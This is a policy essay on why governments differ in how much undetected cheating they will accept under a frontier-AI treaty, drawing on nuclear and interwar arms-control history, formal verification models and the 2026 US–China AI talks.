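# Why states differ in their tolerance of undetected cheating on AI limits

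## What it means to tolerate undetected cheating, and where AI talks stand

A government that signs an arms control agreement accepts some chance that a rival will cheat, go unnoticed and come out ahead. Governments differ in how large a chance they will take, and so in how much checking they insist on before they sign. The same difference would shape any treaty limiting frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems of the day. No such treaty exists, and much of the evidence on the subject comes from efforts to control older weapons.

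In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, but the number mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Unless its inspectors could visit the site, a government could not be sure what had caused a suspicious tremor. Those visits would also let the inspectors spy. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI limits, points out that neither figure came from a technical expert; each was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept.

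Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments detect 70 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of which are secret tests. If inspectors chose sites at random and always recognised a test site, seven inspections would have about a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one test, and three would have about a 20 per cent chance. Certainty would take 66 inspections. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites first, but with a limited number of visits they could still miss every test. Seismologists can estimate the number of ambiguous tremors, but their expertise can't settle whether a 42 per cent chance of detection is good enough.

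The Soviet figure of three probably also reflected how many foreign visits Moscow would tolerate, a judgement more about spying than about American cheating. Both numbers were bargaining positions, so neither was necessarily its government's real limit.

The talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty that the two powers signed later that year excluded underground tests, the category that called for intrusive checks. This exclusion let the two powers avoid agreeing on how much doubt to accept.

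Technical evidence narrowed the argument but did not settle it. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, gives the example of cavity decoupling, which muffles a nuclear explosion by setting it off inside a large underground cavity. The method was real, but its usefulness to a cheating state depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces the state would leave. Opponents of a full test ban chose the assumptions most favorable to the cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled the treaty out. Supporters stressed how hard decoupling was and what a state would suffer if caught. Both sides made technical claims, but neither side's standard for an acceptable treaty followed from the science alone.

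### The basic terms

Verification is the means one party uses to check whether another is keeping an agreement, together with the judgement it makes from the results. The definition includes judgement because instruments measure tremors or power consumption, and a person has to decide whether a reading amounts to a violation.

Monitoring takes two forms. National technical means are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote collection, which it uses without the rival's help. Cooperative monitoring needs the inspected state's consent. The on-site visits of 1963 would have been one example, and for AI it would include inspections of data centres, declarations of their activity, and devices on the chips.

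Residual uncertainty is the doubt about compliance that remains after all agreed checks are complete. Tolerance, written q*, is the largest chance of undetected cheating by a rival at which a state will still sign. A state whose q* is 5 per cent would sign if it thought the checks left a 3 per cent chance of undetected cheating, and would refuse at 10 per cent. A state with low tolerance therefore demands more verification. Governments do not announce a q*, so outsiders have to infer it from what a government asks for, and the inference is rough, as the Soviet three suggests.

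### What an AI agreement might limit

An AI agreement could restrict several different things, and cheating would look different in each case.

Daley considers compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, the easiest thing to monitor. Large data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their operators to hand over usage logs. His test case is a US–China agreement under which each side must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. A state could cheat by training a model in a hidden data centre, or by splitting one run among several firms or countries so that each part stays below the threshold. Even if no one cheats, better algorithms may let a developer use a permitted run to achieve the capability that the drafters meant to prevent.

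Another agreement might limit automated AI research, in which AI systems themselves design and run the experiments that lead to the next generation of models. A state could cheat by letting its laboratories continue this research in secret, using chips declared for another purpose. Satellite pictures would be of little use, because the chips would sit in known buildings and might draw about as much power as before. Inspectors would need to know which models and code ran on the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats that kind of identification as much of the problem for almost any AI rule.

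A rule about release would forbid developers from widely releasing a powerful model before testing it. In Baker and colleagues' example, the tests measure how much a model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicate unmanageable risk, the developer must address that risk before large-scale deployment. A state could cheat by letting its firms skip the tests or doctor the results. More subtly, a firm could submit one model for testing and release another. Drafters would also have to decide whether giving an untested model to an intelligence agency counts as release.

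### Seeing, seeing in time, and accepting doubt

People arguing about verification often conflate three questions: whether anyone can detect a violation, whether they will detect it in time, and how much doubt is acceptable.

On the first, Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic. They consider large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of such chips are what the owner claims, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that record such things as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence work. They think a full version of any one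 of the six could verify compliance without the rest. But they were writing in 2025 about equipment that mostly did not exist, and they expected a determined state to be able to get round the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Detection can also come too late. If an inspector discovers a forbidden training run after the developer has finished the model and copied it, the inspector has, as Daley puts it, information and not a warning. Late discovery probably does more harm here than it did with nuclear tests, where a state that learned of a secret explosion a month afterwards had lost a month. A month after training ends, a model can be in a hundred places, and closing the data centre would not remove those copies. One argument for watching compute is that a large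 run needs chips, power and coordination, so it can produce evidence before the model is complete.

Even if engineers had answered both of those questions, with known error rates, governments would still have to decide how large a secret run the system must be able to catch, how fast, and with what probability. Daley makes this point with zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof can limit what an inspection gives away, but Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Tolerance refers only to that decision, and two governments with the same instruments could reach opposite decisions because one is more secretive, further ahead in AI, more suspicious, or weaker at home.

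Daley's central claim is that, in practice, the three questions affect one another in a loop. A state that fears spying restricts access to its data centres, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to call for a stricter standard. Meeting the stricter standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. If he is right, better monitoring technology could make agreement harder, because an AI system that is good at spotting a forbidden run in a stream of data is also good at extracting secrets from it.

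He is cautious about applying the older cases to AI. Nuclear history can help us reason about access, leakage and doubt, but some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader might see nothing to gain from restraint, and no amount of inspection would give it a reason to accept limits.

### The US–China record in 2026

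The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, and in 2026 their leaders put AI on the agenda of three meetings. They have agreed to talk and to warn each other, but not to anything that inspectors could check.

During his state visit to China from 13 to 15 May, President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping to launch talks on AI between their governments. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported the agreement and described the planned round as the first such dialogue under the Trump administration. In a commentary later that month, Fudan University (2026) made the modest claim that the summit had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", and the summit does not support a much stronger one.

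The first concrete proposal came on 20 September, days before Xi's return visit to Washington. After talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". According to the same report, Trump objected to anything stronger, arguing that slowing AI development would help China catch up. On the day he received Xi, Trump posted that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). By China's account, Xi told him that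 the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

The visit ended on 25 September with two agreements. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. It used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not just for machines smarter than people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two agreements but used the term "AI".

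Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A channel like this depends on each government reporting its own problems. It sets no limits on AI, and there is no agreed procedure for finding out about an accident that a state doesn't report. Daley's test case also aims to provide warning, but it relies on declarations that the other side can check. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set a further limit by saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

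Bessent went slightly further in a speech in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him as saying that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. Exchanging advice on testing falls short of requiring tests, and even further short of letting a rival confirm the results.

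Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, three days after Washington moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi asked for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. Xi sounds more eager to cooperate than Trump, but his general request for coordination commits China to very little, and none of these reports mentions an offer from him to cap Chinese training or admit foreign inspectors.

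The next day Bessent announced a more definite agreement. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention no means of checking. Of everything the two sides discussed in 2026, this pledge comes closest to a limit on conduct, and it would be very hard to verify. Whether a person approves a strike depends on software and orders inside a military command, which satellites can't observe. Probably neither government wants to hand major strikes to a machine anyway, so the promise required little of them and the question of doubt never came up. The pledge is therefore weak evidence that they tolerate a great deal of doubt.

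Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of the round of talks due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

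## A simple model of how much undetected cheating a state can accept

If the United States and China ever negotiated real limits on AI, each government would weigh the treaty's benefits against the chance that the other would cheat and the damage if the cheating worked.

### A bookkeeping rule

A short formula can make that weighing explicit. It is a home-made simplification, not a result from the literature, and its use is to separate causes that people tend to run together. A state signs if

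g ≥ p · q · h

where

- g is the state's gain from an agreement that works;
- p is the probability, in the state's own judgement, that the rival will try to cheat;
- q is the chance that an attempt goes undetected until it is too late to respond;
- h is the harm to the state if that happens.

The right-hand side is the loss the state expects from cheating. Dividing both sides by p · h gives its tolerance, the largest q at which it will still sign:

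q* = g / (p · h)

Since q is a probability, q* cannot exceed 1. Both are conditional on the rival trying to cheat, so a state with a q* of 0.2 accepts a one-in-five chance that an attempt would escape detection. The chance that the rival both tries and escapes is p · q, which is smaller.

A state that sets g at 1 and h at 10 expects successful cheating to do it ten times as much harm as the agreement does it good. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival will try to cheat, its tolerance is 1/(0.2 × 10), or 0.5, so it can accept checks that miss half of all attempts. If it grows more suspicious and raises p to 0.5, its tolerance falls to 0.2. If it also comes to think that AI will decide the whole rivalry, and raises h to 50, its tolerance falls to 0.04, and the checks must catch 24 attempts out of 25. Its tolerance changes even though the sensors and inspectors are the same in all three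 cases. A very trusting state, with p at 0.05 and h at 10, has a tolerance of 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so it would sign with no verification at all.

The harm from cheating, h, includes only the extra damage a state suffers because it relied on the deal and held back, since the rival would be building AI anyway without an agreement. A government can easily overstate h by counting the whole danger of a powerful rival, and it will then set its tolerance too low.

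The rule treats a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1, but a government facing possible ruin may not be willing to average this way. Such a government would demand more verification than the formula implies.

### Detection also deters

The rule treats p and q as independent, but a rival that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. Inspection theorists account for this in their models. In *Inspection games in arms control*, Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) assume that a state decides strategically whether to break a treaty, and look for the inspection scheme that would ideally lead it to comply.

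Better checks therefore reduce a state's expected loss in two ways, by catching more cheating and by deterring it. Suppose p and q are both 0.5 and h is 10. The state expects to lose 2.5 from the rival's cheating and gain 1 from the agreement, so it refuses to sign. New inspections then cut q to 0.3. If the rival were still as likely to cheat, the expected loss would be 1.5 and the state would still refuse. But the rival is now less likely to get away with cheating, and if that lowers p to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.6 and the state signs.

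In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how likely detection must be to deter cheating when two countries agree to pause frontier AI development. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer is worth 3.2. A country that cheats and is caught in time ends up in the race. If q is the probability that it isn't caught in time, cheating is worthwhile only if 3.2q + 1.0(1 − q) is more than 2.5. This requires q to be above about 0.68, so a 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating.

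This standard is very lax in one sense, because a rival that went ahead anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that trusts the rival to make this calculation can set p near zero and accept a q of 0.68. But one that thinks the rival might be reckless, or might value victory at more than 3.2, has to consider what happens if deterrence fails.

Gan gives a formula for that stricter standard too. With the example's numbers, cutting the success rate of an attempt to 10 per cent at the start of the pause takes about six times as much monitoring as deterrence does. Each country would be willing to pay for only about 1.7 times as much as deterrence takes, which lowers the success rate to 51 per cent. These figures come from made-up payoffs and an assumed price for monitoring, so they can't be used to estimate real budgets. But the gap between the two standards doesn't depend on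 the particular numbers, and two governments could disagree about the same inspection plan because one wants to deter cheating and the other wants to be safe from it.

### Coe and Vaynman's model

Arming is expensive, and rivals could in principle save the money by agreeing to whatever outcome an arms race would produce. They rarely do, seemingly because they fear secret cheating. But a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side inspect it, so something must make states unwilling to be inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), the best-known formal treatment of the problem, tries to explain this unwillingness.

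The model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. They bargain in rounds over a set of disputed issues. In each round, the monitoring state either offers a settlement or takes a costly action, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The arming state decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it secretly decides whether to invest in new weapons. In an arms control deal, the arming state does not invest, and the monitoring state rewards it with better offers.

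Such a deal can survive the temptation to cheat if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following.

- δ is the weight that both states put on the next round compared with the present one. At 0.95, a benefit next round is worth 95 per cent of the same benefit now.
- λ is the chance that one round of secret investment succeeds.
- k is the cost of that investment.
- τ is the chance that the monitoring state detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
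- W is what conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the new weapons.
- V is what it would get if the other side caught it and punished it.
- S is the surplus from the deal, meaning everything the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from cheating, W − V, multiplied by the chance of winning it and discounted by one round, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, because it would be better off with no deal if it gave away more. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the cheater forfeits the reward. This happens if its investment succeeds, since the new weapons then become known and the deal ends, or if the investment fails and the other side notices.

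Under this condition, the checks must let fewer attempts through when the prize from cheating is bigger. With δ at 0.95, λ at 0.1, k at 0.05 and S at 1, a prize of 5 gives a temptation of 0.425, and the monitoring state needs a detection chance of at least 0.39 in each round. A prize of 8 gives a temptation of 0.71 and raises the minimum to 0.72. These detection chances are per round, whereas q in the bookkeeping rule covers a whole attempt. A state that kept investing until it either succeeded or got caught would succeed about 22 per cent of the time in the first case and 13 per cent in the second.

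The gain from cheating depends partly on what the treaty allows. Coe and Vaynman point out that limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody is supposed to have any. By the same logic, an AI agreement that left both sides with strong systems might need less monitoring than one that took them back to weak ones.

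Coe and Vaynman call a deal "closed" if the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites, or national technical means. A closed deal works when those means already provide the minimum chance of detection. In their reading, this was true of the naval treaties between the world wars and the SALT I missile limits of 1972. When national technical means fall short, the arming state has to make up the difference by admitting inspectors, permitting overflights or reporting on itself. Coe and Vaynman call a deal that depends on this cooperative monitoring "open".

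### If inspectors learned no secrets

Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. This would be true even if the arming state could quickly acquire a decisive weapon and the other side could respond only slowly.

Without a deal, the arming state would arm just as quickly as it would by cheating, and the other side would respond just as slowly. With perfect monitoring, the other side learns of cheating at once, so it is no worse placed than if it had never signed. The deal therefore carries no military risk, and as long as it lasts it saves both sides the cost of arming. Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect, because the arming state would lose those savings if the deal ended.

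The result depends on the rounds being short. With the numbers above, the deal fails once the prize from cheating passes about 10.5, even if detection is certain, because the cheater has a 10 per cent chance of finishing its weapon within a single round, before the other side can react. If the prize is large enough, that chance is worth taking. Coe and Vaynman's proofs, in their online appendix, avoid this problem by making λ and k as small as necessary, which amounts to making the rounds very short. If each round is a tenth as long, with λ at 0.01, k at 0.005 and δ at 0.995, the limit on the prize rises to about 100. No prize could be that large in this example, because everything the two states are bargaining over is worth only 20.

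On this reading, temptation stops mattering once the monitoring state can detect cheating and respond much faster than the cheater can finish. For AI, that speed depends heavily on the monitoring equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that would check the use of AI chips from the inside, notes that if verification is close to real time, a cheater would have to do something decisive perhaps within hours. Few people expect a training run to produce a decisive result that fast. If inspectors came twice a year, a cheater would have months to act.

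### The transparency–security trade-off

Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful to an enemy. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles, for example, also learns how to attack it. This is the transparency–security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman think is the main reason arms control is so rare. In the model, opening up raises τ, but it also raises what the monitoring state could expect from a war or an arms race and lowers what the arming state could expect.

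The minimum openness for a deal is the lowest detection chance that deters the arming state from cheating. The maximum openness is the highest detection chance at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than exploit what its inspectors have learned. An open deal is therefore possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

In the example with a prize of 8, the minimum detection chance was 0.72. Suppose that inspections good enough to reach 0.6 would reveal how to cripple the arming state's forces. The maximum is then below the minimum, so no deal is possible. A smaller prize or a less revealing kind of inspection could make one possible. If the prize were 5, any detection chance from 0.39 up to 0.6 would work. If the prize stayed at 8 but a redesigned inspection raised the maximum to 0.8, the two sides could settle anywhere between 0.72 and 0.8. Coe and Vaynman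 credit such a redesign with making the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible, and they blame the lack of any safe level of inspection for the failure to settle the dispute over Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war.

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) treats the trade-off between transparency and security as a feature of every agreement with monitoring provisions, but one that varies in how much transparency harms security. Coe and Vaynman argue that this depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what else they would see. They compare a ban on making the explosive material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Making the material takes a few large plants that are hard to disguise. Building the bomb is a small job that a state could do at many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access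 to those bases and would learn much more in the process.

The bookkeeping rule subtracts this loss from g. A state gains less from the treaty if it must open its own data centres to get access to its rival's, so its tolerance falls. Tighter inspections can therefore lower both q and the highest q that a state will accept.

In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the trade-off is bad enough to put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look nearly identical, so checks have to be intrusive. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so intrusive checks would expose a great deal, probably including algorithms and training data. Nuclear inspectors had an easier job, since a visit to a power plant revealed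 little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts much of this for AI in general but makes an exception for superintelligence. Work on superintelligence would probably be distinguishable from most civilian AI, and no economy can depend on a system that nobody has built yet. A deal to control it might therefore hold even if the trade-off is far from ideal.

That argument is only half convincing. Very large training runs are few and conspicuous, and Daley places big computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to tell from civilian sites, and biological laboratories, which aren't. But an AI laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train new models and do safety research. Daley also says that a monitor checking that a run stayed below a threshold could learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks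 are, and which sites do national-security work. The trade-off is probably still significant for a cap on the largest training runs, but less severe than for a limit on military AI.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

Coe and Vaynman's model has only one state that might arm, whereas both the United States and China would be under suspicion. In the appendix, they let both sides arm and monitor each other and get similar results, with no deal possible if the trade-off is too severe for either. The model's other assumptions are harder to apply to AI limits.

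In the model, the monitoring state may miss an investment but never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman concede in a footnote that a high rate of false alarms would make deals harder to sustain, because a state could be punished when it hadn't cheated. AI monitors would probably have this problem, since a large permitted job can resemble a forbidden one. If a system wrongly accused an honest state in only 2 per cent of months, a three-year agreement would still have about a 52 per cent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Making the system more sensitive would lower q, but it would also produce more false accusations, each of which reduces g. Daley proposes graduated consequences, starting with closer inspection, which would make mistakes less harmful but also give a real cheater more time.

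Both sides in the model know all the payoffs, but nobody knows the payoffs for AI. Gan says that the paper's values for survival and strategic control aren't based on evidence. A monitoring state that can't tell whether the prize from cheating is 5 or 8 has to decide whether to demand a detection chance of 0.39 or 0.72, and a cautious government will choose 0.72. A rival that believes the prize is 5 will see that demand as an excuse for spying.

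The burden of monitoring is also uncertain. Coe and Vaynman leave out its financial cost, which they consider trivial compared with the cost of arming, and focus on the secrets inspectors could learn. Gan includes the financial cost for each country but assumes that inspectors learn no secrets. Real states would have to pay for monitoring and also risk exposing secrets, so they would probably agree to less monitoring than Gan's example suggests.

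The assumption that fits AI worst may be that a state can still respond after it detects cheating. In the argument about perfect monitoring, the monitoring state reacts as fast as it would have without a deal. A country that has paused its own AI development may not be able to, because it has to restart. Both sides also keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the time a cheater needs to catch up. In Gan's example, a trailing country that starts to cheat on the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months, although the visible gap between the two hasn't changed. Monitoring that was just good enough to deter cheating on the first day would have missed 68 per cent of attempts. By month 24, the same monitoring would miss about 83 per cent, because it would have less time to detect them. Instruments that met a state's standard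 when it signed could therefore fail that standard later, even if they worked as well as before.

The injured state must also be willing to carry out its response. In Gan's game, the threat to punish cheating by restarting the race is believable with the payoffs of the main example. But Gan also tries much worse risks, taken from the scenario behind the paper, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start and a 2.3 per cent chance if both keep to a three-year pause. With those risks, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching its rival. The rival can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it until safety research has made a race less deadly, about six months into the pause. A government that fears AI more than it fears its rival could therefore find cheating the hardest to deter.

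## Open and closed societies: what outsiders can see and what inspectors would expose

A government negotiating over inspections already knows something about its rival, and how much it knows depends largely on how open the rival's society is. Openness affects both q and g in the bookkeeping rule because it determines how much outsiders can already see and how much inspectors would expose.

An open society reveals a lot to outsiders. Newspapers report on weapons programmes, legislators argue about budgets in public, companies file accounts, lawsuits bring internal emails into court, and employees who change jobs take their knowledge with them. A closed society publishes less and punishes people who talk, so its rivals depend on satellites and spies and want inspections to supply the information they lack.

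Suppose, with invented numbers, that two rivals each want q, the chance that an attempt to cheat goes undetected, to be no higher than 0.2. Using only public sources and spying, the closed state would catch 60 per cent of the open state's attempts, while the open state would catch only 20 per cent of the closed state's. If inspections work independently of those sources, inspectors would need to catch half of all attempts in the open state and three quarters in the closed one.

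A closed state also has more to lose from inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare two imaginary countries. In one, the press is free and civilian firms own the sites that inspectors would visit, so the visits reveal little that isn't already public. In the other, the army runs the sites and helps keep the government in power, so inspectors might also learn about the condition of the economy, corruption among officials or dissent in the ranks, which the government wants to hide from its own people as well as from foreigners.

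Each side can therefore honestly think the other unreasonable. The open state proposes the same number of visits for both and considers this generous, since its rival can already read its newspapers. The closed state sees that equal visits would reveal far more new information about it than about its rival, and it may be relying on secrecy to make up for weakness elsewhere. During the Cold War, the United States believed that its openness put it at a disadvantage, so it pressed for inspections, and the Soviet Union resisted them.

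Iraq in the 1990s is an extreme case. To be sure that Iraq had given up its banned weapons, United Nations inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup, so Saddam had good reason to fear inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that the programmes were still running.

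Even ordinary commercial inspections can run into this problem. China has revised its counter-espionage law, and GMP Compliance's *Counter-Espionage Law* warns that the authorities could now, in theory, punish audit or inspection work. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a German trade association said many German drug-factory inspectors were refusing to visit China, although China had not arrested any Western drug inspector. AI laboratories are far more sensitive than drug factories, so a treaty would have to give AI inspectors firm legal protection.

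### Britain and France between the wars

Britain and France were both democracies, but they couldn't agree on inspections in more than a decade of disarmament talks after the First World War. Closed government alone therefore doesn't explain why states disagree about inspections.

The great powers did agree to limit the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, in the Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930, and neither treaty provided for inspectors. A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard that spies and reporters could watch. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that inspection was "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships or checking the size of their guns. A navy could secretly add a little tonnage, but the Admiralty thought it would readily detect a large excess. In terms of the bookkeeping rule, q was high only for violations whose harm, h, was small. Italy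 was still bound by the Washington treaty after Mussolini made the country a dictatorship, and its battleships were no harder to see than before.

Armies and air forces were much harder to limit. Factories that made civil aircraft could switch to bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men from civilian life. But both governments had evidence that inspectors could cope with this, because Allied teams had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. The French admitted that the supervision had worked. The British evidently agreed, since they worried in the 1920s about how to monitor Germany after the supervision ended.

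France insisted on inspectors in any agreement on land or air forces. It wanted continuing assurance that Germany remained militarily weaker, and it didn't think it could get this from spies alone.

Britain refused to admit inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. A year later the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard". The government was hiding the shortages from France as well as from possible enemies. Britain had guaranteed France against a German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and ministers feared that the French would decide the guarantee was worthless if they saw how low the stocks were. American officials also worried that Japanese inspectors might learn too much about the defences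 of the Philippines.

These democracies disagreed because they had different secrets to protect and faced different enemies they needed to monitor. The British also thought that limits on the German army needed inspection, so they objected only to being inspected themselves.

One dispute can't show that the type of government makes no difference, and Coe and Vaynman chose this one to support a theory in which secrets matter most. They still expect two open rivals to agree more easily than a pair that includes a closed one, but they leave this for others to test. The dispute does count against the idea that an open society has little to fear from inspectors, because Britain's government kept the state of its stores secret despite a free press and an elected parliament.

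An open society's enthusiasm for inspections may depend on the assumption that its own people will do the inspecting. In the 1980s, during the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed that inspectors be allowed to go anywhere at any time. American officials then considered what Soviet inspectors could do with the same right and concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal. They worried about exposing stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and the CIA even recommended doing without inspections. Washington later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had come to suspect that their own generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

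### The missile freeze and SALT I

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Americans wanted extensive inspections of missile bases and civilian space-launch sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited these missiles without using inspectors. The Soviet Union was still a closed society, so a change in openness can't explain why they reached agreement this time.

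Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without its help. Vaynman later gave a different explanation with Volpe in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They point out that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. But military missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so knowing where a launch pad was didn't show what it was for.

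By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was moving its missiles into hardened underground silos, while its space rockets grew larger and kept using well-known launch sites with a lot of equipment around them. In a 1971 estimate, American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart, which they attributed to physical differences between the rockets and their facilities, not to better cameras.

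The two explanations are compatible, since someone still had to photograph the silos. The second matters more for AI, because sharper images don't help if permitted and forbidden activities look the same.

### Telling uses apart

Vaynman and Volpe turn this into a general theory with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. They judge it by the technology's physical features, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how quickly they could convert civilian equipment into weapons. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more about other things in the process when the technology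 is widely used.

They applied the theory to 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after about 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national technical means or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and spacecraft after about 1970: almost no agreements |

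The only agreement in the bottom right-hand cell is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system. The technology in the nuclear cell is narrow, so inspectors can check it without exposing much else. In 1967 West German officials complained that the Soviets would use international inspectors to steal nuclear technology. But they raised no fears about other military secrets, and they recognized that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

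Spacecraft are the closest parallel to AI. In the 1960s a few satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence was confident that it could tell an orbiting weapon from a scientific satellite, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 included no verification provisions. In the following decade, spacecraft became more versatile, and armed forces and businesses came to depend on satellites. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it.

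When the superpowers tried in 1978 and 1979 to ban anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans considered the Shuttle civilian and refused, but they struggled to find a way to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by disclosing information. The United States was the more open society, yet it was unwilling to let its rival inspect a civilian technology that the rival distrusted.

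Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the same "dead zone" as spacecraft. They suggest giving up on rules about possession and making rules about conduct instead, because outsiders can observe the effects of actions. But a state could then respond only after the damage, which would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

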